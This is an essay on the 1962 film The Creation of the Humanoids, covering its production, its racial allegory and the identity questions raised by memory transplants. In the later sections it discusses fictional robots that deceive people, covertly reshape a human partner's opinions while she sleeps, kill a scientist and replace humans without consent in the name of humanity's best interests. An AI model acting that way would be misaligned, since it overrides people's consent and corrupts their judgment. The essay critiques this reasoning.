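# The Creation of the Humanoids (1962): robot personhood, prejudice and the replacement of humanity

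## How the film was made and what happens in it

*The Creation of the Humanoids* is a 1962 American science fiction film about a society that depends on robots, though many people hate them. Wesley Barry directed it from a script by Jay Simms, and Barry's small company, Genie Productions, made it in colour on very little money. It has almost no action. The characters stand in bare, brightly painted rooms and argue about whether a machine can be a man. The hero, a leading member of a movement against robots, turns out to be a robot himself.

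### The story

In the opening narration, quoted by the film blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, a nuclear war lasts 48 hours and kills 92 percent of humanity within two weeks. The survivors have too few children to replace themselves, and they build robots to restore their cities. By the 23rd century, people rely on and work beside humanoids, which are hairless, blue-grey robots with metallic eyes and a roughly human shape. The slur for a humanoid is "clicker".

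Captain Kenneth Cragis belongs to the Order of Flesh and Blood, a human organisation that harasses humanoids and wants the state to dismantle them or make them look like machines. One night he stops two humanoids, one of whom has a forged card, on their way to the temple. This is the robots' name for the station where they recharge and exchange information with a central computer called the father-mother. The Order's suspicions lead it to the laboratory of Dr. Raven, who secretly performs the thalamic transplant, an operation that moves a dead person's memory and personality into a robot double. A robot kills Raven just before Cragis bursts in.

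Cragis then learns that his sister Esme is in rapport with a humanoid called Pax. Rapport is a registered partnership between a human and a humanoid matched to that human's mind. He goes to her home at two in the morning, damages Pax's arm and fails to change her mind. Esme's friend Maxine Megan arrives, and she and Cragis fall in love.

Two humanoids take the couple to the temple. Raven is there, alive again as a replica, and Cragis learns that he is a replica too. He had died of a cerebral haemorrhage, and the robots reached his body before anyone else. He refuses to believe it until the humanoids stab him and he pulls the blade out unharmed. Maxine had died three months earlier, when Cragis and the Order set off a bomb meant for robots. The humanoids cite the prime law, or rule one, which obliges robots to act in humanity's best interests. They say humanity is dying out, so they are moving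 it into new bodies. Cragis, whose job is to study ageing, reflects that he has been both seeking immortality and trying to destroy it. One more modification will let him and Maxine have children. Raven turns to the camera and tells the audience, "Of course the operation was a success or you wouldn't be here."

### The R-numbers

Every robot has a grade, its R-number, which measures its likeness to a human being. The dialogue fixes these points on the scale:

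| Grade | In the film |
|---|---|
| R-1 | The first robot, ungainly and limited |
| R-20 | Equals a man in thought and function, but still looks like a machine |
| R-21 | The first humanoid, the work of an inventor named Hollister Evans |
| R-34 | The factory model that the robots buy on the black market for conversion; it has no fear circuits |
| R-49 | Pax |
| R-58 | Acto, the humanoid who deals with Raven |
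| R-70 | The legal limit |
| R-96 | A replica, with the looks, memory and personality of a particular dead person |
| R-100 | A complete human, able to reproduce |

A robot's rating has little to do with intelligence above R-20, because an R-20 already thinks as well as a man. The narrator explains that Evans gave the next model a human shape because people disliked working beside, and talking to, a machine that could out-think them. Higher models add humour (Esme paid extra for Pax's), fear, hatred, taste and smell, and a person's memories. The last four points seem to represent only the ability to reproduce, since a member of the Order who has examined a captured replica finds that it lacks hardly any other human power. The ceiling at R-70 therefore limits how closely a robot can resemble a human, but not what it can know or work out.

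Raven's operation takes a robot past the ceiling in one step, from R-34 to R-96. The person being replicated must have died less than six hours earlier. The replica wakes unaware that anything has happened and lives as the dead person did, except between four and five each morning, when its human personality switches off and it reports to the temple.

### Errors in published synopses

The robots conspire, break the law and kill Raven, but they never set out to defeat the people they serve, and the body that runs their scheme calls itself the Robot Central Committee for the Preservation of Mankind. Two catalogue descriptions get this wrong. In the first of two short synopses in TCM's *The Creation of the Humanoids*, a page on the Turner Classic Movies website, the robots rebel and "go to war with the remnants of humanity". Indiana University's *Creation of the Humanoids* likewise has them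 turning against the survivors.

Cragis's sister loves a humanoid, and Raven transfers memory and personality. TCM's second synopsis mistakenly describes the hero's girlfriend falling in love with a humanoid and a mad scientist giving the robots blood transfusions, though the same page also carries a largely accurate account of the plot by the critic Glenn Erickson.

Accounts of the film disagree about the birth rate. The narrator puts it below 1.4 per union, meaning fewer than 1.4 children per couple, as TCM correctly reports. Some accounts give 1.4 percent instead. That would be 14 births a year for every 1,000 people, which does not by itself make a population shrink. Cragis later gives a second figure, 2.8 per contract, and adds that over a quarter of newborns are "useless mutants". Sci-Fi Film Fiesta treats 2.8 as the actual birth rate, which is hard to reconcile with the average of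 1.4 in the same speech. The figure makes more sense as the number of births a couple would need, because subtracting a quarter from 2.8 leaves 2.1, roughly the number of children per couple that keeps a population steady.

Two otherwise careful reviews make smaller mistakes. *'The Creation of the Humanoids' (1962) at 1hr 15 min* (2017), from the University of Sydney, gives the length of the war as forty minutes, but in the dialogue it is 48 hours. Erickson writes in *The Creation of the Humanoids & War Between the Planets* that a replica's body lasts 150 years, rather than the 200 stated in the film.

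### The people who made it

Barry had worked in films since he was seven. He became a silent star because of his freckles, which his first producers had made him hide under greasepaint. He played opposite Mary Pickford in *Daddy-Long-Legs* (1919), then had leading roles in films such as *Dinty* (1920). Moria's *The Creation of the Humanoids (1962)* describes him as a bit player of the 1920s and 1930s, which is accurate only for the later part of his acting career. By the 1950s he was producing and directing low-budget westerns and other B-movies, and he also worked as an assistant director on larger productions. According to the online review *Creation of the Humanoids (US 1962)*, his only earlier work in science fiction was shooting additional scenes for *Invaders from Mars* (1953).

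Simms did more work in the genre. He wrote *The Giant Gila Monster* and *The Killer Shrews* (both 1959), *Panic in Year Zero!* (1962), about a family after a nuclear attack, and *The Resurrection of Zachary Wheeler* (1971). The credits present the story of *Humanoids* as his own, though Movies and Mania (2020) lists a novel by Jack Williamson as an uncredited source.

The film was made in 1960 but did not reach cinemas until 1962. According to Movies and Mania, trade papers reported the shoot in the summer of 1960 under the working title *This Time Around* or *This Time Tomorrow*. IMDb lists the first as an alternative title. The film bears a 1960 copyright date, and the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences dates its completion to August 1960. Barry's shooting location is unknown.

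The director shot the film in Eastmancolor, though low-budget films of the time could still be black and white, and he hired two men with major reputations despite the small budget. Hal Mohr, the cinematographer, had won two Academy Awards. Jack Pierce had designed the makeup for Frankenstein's monster, the Mummy and the Wolf Man at Universal Pictures. Both had worked on *Phantom of the Opera* (1943). Scott Essman's short IMDb biography, *Jack P. Pierce (1889-1968)*, describes it as Pierce's only monster film in colour.

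Pierce's career had declined by then, so Barry may have been able to hire him cheaply. Universal had dismissed him in 1946. Psychotronic Review's *5 May Psychotronic Anniversaries* (2026) considers the reasons a mystery, but Essman attributes the dismissal to the studio's merger with International Pictures, when many department heads were replaced. Pierce spent the rest of his career on low-budget films and television, ending with the talking-horse comedy *Mister Ed*. Mohr was in better standing. The April 1963 masthead of American Cinematographer (1963) listed him as first vice-president of the American Society of Cinematographers.

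### Makeup, sets and sound

TCM's *Jack Pierce* quotes Pierce's rule that makeup exists to help tell the story and must not look "makeuppy". The humanoids' makeup hardly avoids looking "makeuppy", but it does help tell the story, because a blue-grey face means a robot, while an ordinary face could belong to a human or an R-96. The R-96 replicas needed no makeup, so the effect on which the plot depends cost nothing.

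Reviewers disagree about the colour of the humanoids' skin. Moria describes it as green and TCM as purplish-green, while Erickson called it green in the version of his review that TCM carries and bluish in the version on his own site. The film itself may explain this, since Erickson also noticed that the shade varies.

People remember the humanoids' eyes, for which the actors wore large silver contact lenses. The credits list Dr. Louis M. Zabner, by most accounts an optometrist, for "special eye effects", but Movies and Mania attributes the lens design to Pierce, so it is unclear which of them did what. Erickson suspects that the actors could see nothing while wearing the lenses, which would explain their stiff walk and why the humanoids talk without looking at one another.

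The rest of the makeup is usually described as latex caps over the actors' hair, eyebrows stuck down flat, putty over the joins, greasepaint on top and matching rubber gloves. Pierce had reportedly already used similar lenses in *The Brain from Planet Arous* (1957). Both claims are plausible but unconfirmed, as they circulate without a named witness or document.

Ted Rich designed the sets, which consist mostly of plain panels, drapes and geometric shapes under coloured light. Cardboard silhouettes represent the towers of the future city. Erickson thinks some of the panels may have been left standing from earlier films or television programmes. The R-1 costume in the prologue is a reused alien suit from *Earth vs. the Flying Saucers* (1956). The humanoids wear jumpsuits, and the Order wears Confederate caps. Filmuforia's *The Creation of Humanoids (1962)* calls the sets expressionistic and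 praises Mohr's lighting of them, and The Washington Times (2006) enjoyed Rich's "garish pop-art" designs. The University of Sydney's reviewer described the sets as spray-painted cardboard.

The music is electronic, with a wordless female voice wailing over it, and several reviewers compare it to the score of *Forbidden Planet* (1956). The on-screen credit is "Electronic Harmonics by I.F.M.", with no composer named. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta and some film databases credit the music to Edward J. Kay, Barry's co-producer, but no known evidence supports this.

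### A film made of arguments

Erickson estimates that the film has four or five major scenes and perhaps fewer than a hundred camera setups. He gave fewer than fifty in an earlier version, so the figure is an impression. Some shots last most of a minute. The actors stand across the frame, often in threes, and speak in turn. Unknown Hollywood (2020) calls the film "the most talkative film of the Sixties". Reviewers for the Washington Times and the University of Sydney both thought it closer to a play than a film, and the Sydney reviewer mentions that another critic, Robin Bales, suspected it began as a play. No stage original has turned up.

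Because there is so little else to look at, each long scene becomes a debate. In the laboratory, Acto asks Raven why some men hate robots more as robots become more like men, and gets him to admit that men and robots are in many respects brothers. At the Order's meeting, a speaker causes uproar by proposing that a man is no more or less than he thinks himself to be. In Esme's living room, Cragis thinks robots are spoiling people into helplessness, Esme thinks he is simply afraid, and Pax, between serving drinks, observes that every dynasty devises its own end. Cragis and Maxine then argue about whether humanity can hold out. In the temple, the debate is about Cragis himself.

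Simms gives good lines to characters on opposite sides, and Barry's actors deliver nearly all of them in the same level, earnest tone, as if narrating an instructional film. The staging offers few hints about whom to believe. The film also doesn't show Cragis's death, the explosion that killed Maxine or the bombed-out city where Cragis played as a child, so the audience must rely on what the characters say about them. Viewers hear the father-mother's prediction that humanity will be extinct in a couple of hundred years only from the robots who are already replacing people.

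## The Order's hatred of robots and the comparison with racism

Most people in the film live with robots without complaint, and even Cragis tells Maxine that he has nothing against robots as such. The Order of Flesh and Blood objects to humanoids. A speaker at its meeting says they make up about a fifth of the billion or so robots in existence.

This prejudice takes several forms. The mildest is the insult "clicker", which Erickson compares to the N-word. Order members also stop humanoids in the street to inspect their assignment cards, and some maim robots or plant bombs. Many in the Order are disgusted by the idea of a human and a humanoid living as a couple. The law treats humanoids as property, and the authorities can dismantle one for carrying a forged card or unauthorised money. Richard Chatten's favourite line, according to his Filmuforia review, is "the only crime that can be committed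 against a robot is vandalism".

### Three scenes

Cragis and a colleague carry out the street check at night, outside the temple. The two humanoids they stop say they don't have to reveal where they are going, but this right apparently lapses when a member of the Order's surveillance committee asks. One of the men threatens to hold them until their power runs out. When the humanoids say they will report him to the police, the men let them go. Humanoids therefore have some legal protection, though they later complain among themselves that members of the Order "virtually dictate to the police". In the dialogue, which Sci-Fi Film Fiesta records scene by scene, the stated purpose of these checks is "to keep them mindful of their status".

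Cragis then asks Maxine for her card. She is furious, refuses to show it and tells him she feels perfectly safe with robots. He has to accept this because she is a citizen. Viewers later learn that Maxine is a replica, and that she could refuse only because she looks human.

The Order sends Cragis to Esme's home because she has been in rapport with an R-49 for two and a half weeks, which his superiors say could be "most damaging" to their work. He calls the robot, Pax, a "stinking Clicker" and tries to throw him out. Esme uses similar language about her former husband, a "filthy, stinking, drunken, insensitive beast", and says Pax is more of a man than either her husband or her brother. Cragis wrecks Pax's arm to show her how much of a man he is. She replies that Pax would never do such a thing to him, then sends Pax to put sealer on the damage.

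Dan Dinello's *We, robots!* (Salon, 2001) describes the film's robots as morally superior to humans. Pax's restraint is weak evidence for this, because he has no choice. Acto tells Raven that humanoids are "circuited against anger and violence", which leaves them "pretty helpless" among people. Cragis still behaves badly, because he is attacking someone who can't hit back.

The audience first hears about the Telefax bombing in the temple, near the end. Telefax, where Esme is an editor, had been publishing editorials in favour of integration, and the Order set off a bomb in its routing room. Cragis offers the excuse that they were "only trying to discourage the pro-integration editorials" and expected to find only robots there. To him, blowing up a roomful of humanoids is a way to warn an editor, and the bombing counts as a killing only because Maxine was in the room.

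### The evidence for a civil rights allegory

"Integration" was the everyday American word for ending racial segregation. Barry shot the film in 1960, the year Black students began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in Greensboro, North Carolina. By then, segregationists had been bombing Black homes and churches in the South for years. The line about the editorials is therefore the best evidence that Simms had race in mind.

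The Order's costumes are more famous but less conclusive evidence of a comparison with racism. Its members wear Confederate-style caps with powder-blue shirts and a reflective material that reminded Unknown Hollywood of the showy stage designer Bob Mackie. The University of Sydney's reviewer remembers shops selling such caps as novelties for the centenary of the Civil War, and owned one himself. Barry may simply have wanted something cheap. But the script calls for a silly uniform, because Esme mocks it: "You hold meetings. Wear ridiculous clothes." She adds that the members tell one another how superior they are to robots because they know it isn't true. Chatten thinks her speech could easily describe the Ku Klux Klan.

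Raven apologises to Acto for not recognising him, joking that all clickers look alike to him. Raven works with humanoids and is helping them break the law, so Simms evidently didn't think prejudice was confined to the Order.

Rapport recalls the segregationist question of whether you would let your sister marry one. The review on Daily Kos makes this comparison, and Erickson calls the relationship "mechanized miscegenation". Many American states still banned interracial marriage in 1960, and the Supreme Court did not strike down the bans until 1967. Barry seems to have shared some of the period's caution. He dissolves to the next scene as Esme and the robot Pax lean in to kiss, and Cairns, in *The Forgotten*, compares the dissolve to cutting away from an interracial offence. The next scene opens on Cragis and Maxine, who finish their kiss. Both are robots, but at that point they still pass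 for an ordinary couple.

Most critics accept the racial reading in some form. The Washington Times calls the film partly a "civil-rights parable", and Dinello describes the Order as a futuristic Klan that lobbies for laws against robots. Hoberman (2013), in *The now futurism and the then zeitgeist*, agrees that Barry repeatedly compares hostility to clickers, especially over rapport, to racial hostility. He thinks this gives the film some social criticism, but calls it "satire without affect" because the actors show so little feeling. Classics of Science Fiction's *When Does a Bad Movie Become Great* (2021) finds the racial theme obvious and warns readers against reducing the film to it.

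Some writers draw comparisons beyond the Klan. Erickson points out that the Order has a ceremonial dagger, as the Nazi elite did, and bullies ordinary policemen. R.D. Francis, in B&S About Movies' *Creation of the Humanoids (1962)*, reads the clickers as Black people and the Order as the Klan, but also connects the Order with the Red Scare, the American panic about hidden communists. Daily Kos compares the fear of robots that pass for human to the fear of communists.

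The Order's treatment of ordinary humanoids resembles racism. These robots carry cards and do menial work, and their blue-grey skin makes them easy to recognise. The Order's fear of replicas, which look human and secretly report to the temple, resembles the Red Scare, except that the infiltrators are real and numerous, and one of them is a leader of the Order.

### The Order's case

Cragis is a bully, but Simms lets him argue his case at length. He tells Esme that the robots are "killing us with consideration" and "spoiling us into atrophy". If machines do everything, he says, people will have no incentive to achieve anything, and they are already falling behind in knowledge because the machines improve themselves in ways nobody understands. Esme answers that their father similarly opposed space travel, atomic energy and synthetic foods. Atomic energy is an awkward example because the film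 is set after a nuclear war. Pax says that humanoids "only supply means to your ends".

The plot partly supports Cragis. Raven has been struggling to make a robotic arm bend at the elbow and clench its fist, and Acto solves the problem almost at once. But Raven and Cragis both do advanced research, so people haven't given up thinking. Radiation, rather than comfort, has damaged people's ability to have children. Rapport may make the shortage of children worse, though, because humanoids can't reproduce and people filed 100,000 applications for it in the first three months of the year.

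The complaint about politics is stronger. Maxine's father is a director at the Ministry of Politics, which coordinates the ministries that service the selector, a machine that chooses society's leaders. People supply the data, but nobody knows how the selector analyses it, whether it uses all of it or whether it adds more, so machines may in effect be electing the leaders. The dialogue doesn't clearly prove that the selector favours robots, but it is reasonable to worry about a system that nobody can check, whatever one thinks of humanoids. The robots also have political plans, and in the temple they discuss putting replicas into key positions.

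The Order also fears that robots will supplant humans, and one robot does say that they will outnumber humans by the first of next month. It is unclear whether he means all robots, which would leave about a billion people, or only humanoids, which would leave about 200 million. The smaller figure fits the prologue better, since a war that killed 92 percent of the roughly three billion people alive in 1960 would have left 240 million, though the film's war presumably comes later.

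Cragis's last argument is that humanoids are "soulless, Godless imitations of man". He later undermines it by complaining that the robots are organising a pseudo-religion, with temples and a father-mother. Acto points out to Raven that he knows who made him, whereas humans have to take their creator on faith. Erickson has some sympathy for the Order here, because he thinks it is trying to preserve human traditions, including the belief in God as creator. Cragis is a replica who believes he is a man, so he can't detect the absence of a soul, whatever a soul is.

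Several of the Order's factual claims are therefore true or close to it, but they have little to do with its remedy, which is to dismantle humanoids or make them look like machines. If every humanoid had a metal casing, robots would still do the work and outnumber people, and the selector would still choose the leaders. Dismantling all the humanoids would reduce the number of robots, but it would leave the selector and about 800 million other robots in place. The Order's programme would fully solve only one problem, that some robots look like people. Cragis doesn't object to the R-20, which is intelligent but looks like a machine. This is good evidence that dislike of the resemblance came first and the arguments about dependence and politics came later.

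### When the conspiracy is real

Daily Kos suggests that stories about humanoids raise the possibility of a kind of racism "that might well be justified". This is the most serious problem for the civil rights reading. Racists have often falsely claimed that a despised group is secretly plotting to take over. A recent version is the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants. In *The Creation of the Humanoids*, however, the robots do hold secret meetings, plant agents and replace people, and they are about to become the majority.

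Cragis stops two humanoids in the street to humiliate them, notices that one has a forged card, and by chance uncovers part of the conspiracy. An audience could easily conclude that harassment is good police work. The plot also confirms a segregationist's fears about Black Americans if the humanoids stand for them. The comparison is much weaker, though, if the humanoids' powers and plans make them too different from any human minority.

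An essay in Film Cred about race in robot films argues that films long portrayed robots as stupid, clumsy or threatening property that people had to control or destroy for everyone's good. It argues that these portrayals still fed anti-Black beliefs in the 1960s, whether or not the filmmakers intended it. Barry's humanoids are clever and polite, so they avoid most of this stereotype, but they are still property and a threat. The essay also objects to white writers who cast white robots as slaves, which it considers a persecution fantasy. In this film, white actors in blue-grey paint play the main humanoids.

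The film does contain a reply. The humanoids in the temple say they have to act in secret because of the R-70 limit and because the Order "is becoming more powerful every day". They could not have asked permission to make an R-96, and a humanoid who admitted to the project would be dismantled. Acto also tells Raven that the robots send replicas to live among humans and find out why some of them hate humanoids, so that the robots can "adjust and be accepted". On this account the Order helped to cause the infiltration it fears. The timeline loosely supports this, since Cragis has belonged to the Order for more than half his life, while replicas are still few and the robots are still correcting faults in them.

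This reply explains why the robots hide the replicas from the Order, but not why they deceive their friends. Each time Esme sleeps, Pax uses a technique called Morfield's suggestion to make her more sympathetic to the robots, partly because an editor at Telefax can influence other people. She had registered her rapport openly and was in no position to threaten him. Pax can't have planted the views that provoked the bombing, which happened more than two months before their rapport began, but he is now changing the views of the woman who edits the editorials. The robots justify the larger deception, replacing the dead without asking anyone, by claiming to know humanity's best interests.

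Robin Bales complained that the film begins with downtrodden robots and then switches to the future of humanity. The University of Sydney's reviewer replied that stories develop. Both have a point. The early scenes work as an attack on bigotry because the humanoids seem harmless, and the later ones reveal that they weren't. Cragis therefore turns out to be right about some of the facts, but he is still prejudiced, and still wrong to maim Pax and bomb Telefax. Neither act does anything about the selector or the birth rate, and he knew nothing of the robots' plan when he helped to plant the bomb.

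### Esme and Pax

Esme, the film's main spokeswoman for tolerance, bought the personality of her partner, Pax. When Maxine arrives, Esme says of his sense of humour, "I paid extra for it. Say something funny, Pax." He answers that he has a sense of humour but isn't creative. He opens the door, serves the drinks and clears the glasses while the humans argue about him. Hoberman quotes another exchange, in which Pax apologises for giving her a negative feeling and asks, "Shall I turn myself off?"

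Esme describes the relationship as harmonious. She and Pax never argue because he thinks of what she wants when she does, and does it. The rapport operation put part of her into him, and she believes people fall in love when they see a part of themselves reflected in someone else. The critic David Bourdon, whom Hoberman quotes, wrote in 1964 of "narcissistic women" in "programmed 'rapport'". Cairns calls Pax a "combination butler-vibrator". Both descriptions are unkind to Esme, whose human husband was a brute, but the relationship is unequal. Nobody asked Pax whether he wanted her, and she can send him away or have him altered.

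Other humanoids are no better off. Acto works for nothing and says that he neither needs nor wants money because he is satisfied as an R-58, but somebody designed him to be satisfied. The Washington Times describes the robots as slaves by origin. Esme and her brother differ less than they think about this status, since he wants humanoids to look like equipment and she is happy for Pax to look and talk like a man only as long as he does what equipment does.

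Pax tells Esme that he loves her, and that although his housing might last for centuries, "Pax wouldn't" survive her. He tells her that nobody asks to be created. Since he is changing her opinions while she sleeps, she has less control over the household than her receipts suggest. After Cragis and Maxine leave together, he starts laughing at the irony. Esme asks what is so funny, and he says he isn't permitted to answer.

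## Whether the replicas are persons and whether replacing humanity is justified

Pax is laughing because Cragis, who came to throw him out of the house, is a robot too. Cragis learns this in the temple, where Raven and the humanoids try to persuade him that he is still Kenneth Cragis and that they were right to put him in a robot body without asking him, as they intend to do with everyone else.

### Raven's argument about identity

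Raven says the thalamic transplant draws off "everything that makes a man peculiar to himself". He means a man's learning and memory, which interact to produce his personality, abilities and attitudes. The brain is "merely the vault in which the man is stored". His argument has four steps:

1. A man is his learning, memory and personality.
2. The brain only stores them.
3. The transplant moves them from the dead man's brain into a robot.
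4. The robot that now has Cragis's learning, memory and personality is therefore Cragis.

The English philosopher John Locke defended something close to the first step in 1694. He imagined a prince's soul, with all its memories, entering a cobbler's body, and concluded that the resulting man would be the same person as the prince.

The film's law rests on a similar idea. In the dialogue recorded by Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, anyone who gives a humanoid unauthorised money can lose his memory for a year. The man who supplied the conspiracy with stolen robots faces "personal cessation", which will leave him able to do his job but "without a past, without hope". The authorities evidently think that a man is gone once his memory is, even if his body and brain still work. Raven also identifies a man with his memory, but uses this to argue that he survives as long as his memory does.

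His choice of organ is fanciful. The real thalamus mainly relays signals from the senses and the body to the cortex, and it could not store a whole personality. A speaker at the Order's meeting admits that people know very little about what the thalamus does. The argument would work just as well with any other part of the brain.

### The captured replica and the blade

The Order has examined one replica, the robot that killed Raven. It had a simulated heartbeat and breathing, and it thought it was a man. When the Order finally convinced it that it was a robot, it stopped working, and it now stands in front of the meeting as a "senseless hulk". This leads the speaker to suggest that a man is whatever he thinks he is.

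On that view, the replica was a man until the Order convinced him he was a robot. But a machine doesn't become human by believing it is, just as a man who believes he is a robot is still a man. Raven's account fits the case better. Learning the truth from the Order was terrible for the replica, but it had the same memories before and after, so it was the same individual throughout.

The robots in the temple say, roughly, that earlier replicas stopped working when they found out what they were, because the discovery left them without faith and hope. This is fairly good evidence that the replicas have an inner life, since a machine that didn't care about being human would have had no reason to despair. The contradiction between what they had believed and what they learned may simply have jammed the mechanism, but nobody in the film suggests this.

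Cragis gets the same news and survives. When the humanoids stab him to convince him, a reflex cuts off his pain relays. The stabbing proves that his body is artificial, which Raven already concedes in his argument, but it has no bearing on whose memories he has. Cragis still remembers his childhood, and he observes that he can hate, and can kill "like a man".

Cragis survives partly because the robots have improved the procedure. They now erase the memory of dying, and they don't tell a replica about its new body until they think it can bear to know. The missing memory hardly threatens his identity, since people forget accidents and operations without becoming somebody else, and he had blacked out before he died. But the erasure shows that the robots can leave out whatever they judge harmful, and Cragis would have no way of noticing.

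The humanoids seem to have been restrained about replacing people so far. Acto says a replica will be whoever the dead man was, "capable of jealousy, hatred, deceit, murder". He finds it ironic that men with such qualities feel superior to humanoids, and Raven replies that it is a pity these qualities are harder to take out of men than to put into robots.

The hour between four and five in the morning is a bigger difficulty. Dreamless sleep also interrupts a personality, but nobody else uses a sleeper's body. While Cragis's personality is off, his body goes to the temple and reports, and he remembers none of it. Locke also considered a case like this, in which two separate consciousnesses shared one body, one by day and one by night, and thought they would be two persons. If memory makes the man, as Raven believes, then Cragis shares his body with an informer. The daytime Cragis may still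 be Cragis, but he is only part of the replica, and another part works for the robots.

### Whether the operation only makes a copy

Erickson raises the most serious objection in a footnote about Raven, whom the robots have promised to revive in return for his work. He wonders whether the operation moves a person's consciousness or only a blueprint of it. If it moves only a blueprint, Raven's immortality "may be a cruel joke". He compares the new Raven to the "guiltless copy" in John Weldon's *To Be* (1990), a Canadian cartoon about a machine that copies people and destroys the originals.

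The dialogue doesn't settle whether the robot is Cragis. The robots say that they "duplicated and transferred" him, which may mean that they duplicated his body and transferred his mind. Information can be in several places at once, though the phrase "draw off" makes memory sound like a liquid that can't. If Raven can read a dead man's memory into one robot, he could presumably read it into two. Both would remember Cragis's childhood and claim to be him. They would be two people, so they could not both be the one man who died. Having his memories would then not be enough to make a robot Cragis, even if only one robot had them.

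A defender of Raven could reply that it hardly matters whether the replica is strictly the same person as Cragis. If somebody wakes up with Cragis's memories, affections and plans, most of what Cragis cared about in surviving has survived. Many people would find this comforting, but others would feel that they were going to die and a stranger would take their place.

Raven himself doesn't act as if he trusts his operation. When the Order is at the door, Acto suggests that Raven kill himself before the authorities can take his memory. Raven refuses, even though he has the promise of revival and knows more about the transplant than anyone. "You don't know what it is to die," he tells Acto. His refusal may be only instinct, since people can fear things they believe are safe.

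A 2006 review on the science fiction film website Cyberpunk Review raises the question of what happens to a man's soul when he loses his whole body, if losing a leg leaves it unaffected. The comparison makes the transplant seem less drastic than it is. A man who loses a leg goes on thinking throughout, and so might a man whose parts surgeons replaced one at a time, but Cragis died and the robots started him again in a different body.

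The copy objection casts doubt on whether the replica is the man who died, but he is very probably a person either way. He reasons, remembers, loves Maxine and is horrified to learn what he is. A perfect copy of a person would be a new person, with as strong a claim as anyone not to be dismantled, so the objection doesn't support the Order's position. It could seriously weaken the case for the robots' plan, which is meant to save the people who exist, because replacing someone with a copy doesn't save them.

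### Acto's claim for ordinary humanoids

Raven's argument hardly applies to humanoids such as Acto, who carry no dead person's memory. Acto makes his own case in the laboratory, where Raven tells him that men hate what they fear. They fear a robot's logic, endurance and perfect memory, and its ability to plug into a computer and learn in two hours what takes a man years of study.

Acto then turns to their origins. When Raven dismisses the father-mother as "just a machine", Acto replies that human parents are biological machines. Acto can name his makers, Hollister Evans and a device called the Mark 47, whereas Raven must rely on faith. Acto reasons that if Raven's creator made men, and men made humanoids, then both come from the same source. This argument leads Raven to admit that they are brothers.

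The argument proves too much, because it would also make the elevator Raven's brother, since men made that too. Whether a being deserves moral consideration depends on what it is like now, and the film has better evidence of that. Acto holds opinions and asks questions out of curiosity. Pax tells Esme that irony is "a lot more difficult to control than pain", which implies that he feels pain and suppresses it. If he does, Cragis wronged Pax, and not only Pax's owner, by wrecking his arm.

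The evidence of personhood is weaker for other robots. An R-34 has no fear circuits, and the humanoids say a robot learns to laugh, cry, fear and hate only when it becomes a replica. They also pool their knowledge at the temple, and Maxine realises that within a year every robot will have all the knowledge in the world. If learning and memory make an individual, as Raven thinks, it is hard to say what would then distinguish one humanoid from another.

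The transplant raises a question about the robots' standing, because each replica begins as an R-34. The one at the temple has no name and no assignment. The others call what he is about to do "a real sacrifice" and tell him that the decision can be changed if it is against his circuits. He answers that his circuits are "unoffended". This is weak consent, since he was built without fear, but the robots did ask him, whereas they never asked Cragis or Maxine.

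### The case for replacing humanity

The Robot Central Committee defends its plan by appealing to the prime law. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Robots must act in humanity's best interests.
2. Humanity doesn't always know its own best interests.
3. Human bodies can't adapt to the radiation left by war, and humanity will die out in a couple of hundred years.
4. A robot body doesn't age or fall ill and can be renewed every 200 years, and the person survives in it.
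5. The robots should therefore move human minds into robot bodies without asking.

The robots are following rule one, but they have decided that it permits them to deceive people and, in Raven's case, to kill. The Order never understands this. At its meeting, one speaker cries that the robots have "circumvented the prime law". Another opinion is that the robot killed Raven by accident and the law still holds. Cragis tells Maxine that rule one "must no longer exist".

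The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. People are often wrong about what is good for them, but doctors still have to ask before they operate. The robots also need the premise that they may overrule people who would refuse, and they never argue for it.

The robots have a partial defence. Apart from Raven, the people they are known to have replaced were already dead, so replacing them did not shorten their lives. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking, on the assumption that the patient would want to live. That is a reasonable guess about Maxine, who liked robots and is mainly pleased that they made her thinner, but a poor one about Cragis, a leader of the Order.

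Cragis comes to accept the idea, but his approval counts for less than it might because the robots chose which memories he kept and when he would learn the truth. They also brought him to the temple, where he had little choice but to listen, though they assured him he was free to leave.

The deception also harms other people. Maxine's father presumably believes his daughter survived the bombing. If the replica is only a copy, she is dead and he has never had the chance to mourn her. Esme is in the same position with her brother.

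Raven's death is the hardest part to excuse. He had refused to kill himself, so the robots did not have to guess his wishes, as they would with an unconscious man. They could argue that he was about to lose his memory anyway and that they soon brought him back, but that defence works only if the transplant preserves the person. If it only makes a copy, a replica murdered Raven to protect the conspiracy, and the robots replaced him with someone else who does not object to the killing.

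The robots' influence on Esme also undermines their argument. They say that people don't know their own interests, but they also change what people want. Once Pax has spent enough nights making Esme more sympathetic, her support for robots is no longer evidence that the robots are right, or that she would agree to their plan. Pax also uses the rule against harming people to justify keeping the truth from her, on the ground that knowing it would upset her more than his silence does.

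### Checking the forecast

The father-mother predicted humanity's extinction. It also receives the replicas' nightly reports, and its robots would be free of the R-70 limit if the plan succeeded. Because it has so much to gain, its prediction needs an independent check. The film's characters don't get one, but the birth rate given by the narrator makes a rough check possible.

At 1.4 children per couple, each generation is 70 percent as large as the one before. After 200 years, or eight generations of 25 years, the population would be about 5.8 percent of its original size. A population of one billion would shrink to about 58 million, and one of 200 million, the lower of the two possible figures for the film's human population, to about 12 million.

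The population falls further if the 1.4 children per couple include the quarter of newborns whom Cragis calls useless mutants, and if none of that quarter have children. The effective rate is then 1.05 children per couple, which reduces a billion people to about six million in eight generations. To reduce them to a thousand in the same time, the rate would have to fall to about 0.36, roughly a quarter of its present level. At a steady 1.4, that decline would take more than 900 years.

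Extinction in a couple of hundred years therefore requires a further fall in births, which is possible. The narrator puts the rate below 1.4, radiation damage may accumulate, and rapport keeps some people from having children. The father-mother may also have data that the audience never hears. Even without a further fall, humanity would lose about 94 percent of its population, slightly more than the 92 percent who died in the war, so the robots are right that the decline is a serious problem.

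The slower decline weakens the case for secrecy, though, because it leaves time to publish the forecast, let people check it and offer the transplant to volunteers. It also leaves time to try other remedies. Cragis mentions having children by artificial means, and robots that can make a machine reproduce could presumably help with human fertility.

The plan has another drawback that nobody in the temple mentions. If the robots moved everyone into replicas and kept the nightly report, the father-mother would have the use of everyone's body for an hour a day.

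### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson had already written about robots that ruin people by looking after them, in his novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) and his novel *The Humanoids* (1949). In the novelette, a discovery by an inventor named Sledge leads to a war that devastates his planet. He builds humanoids to clear the ruins and gives them a Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

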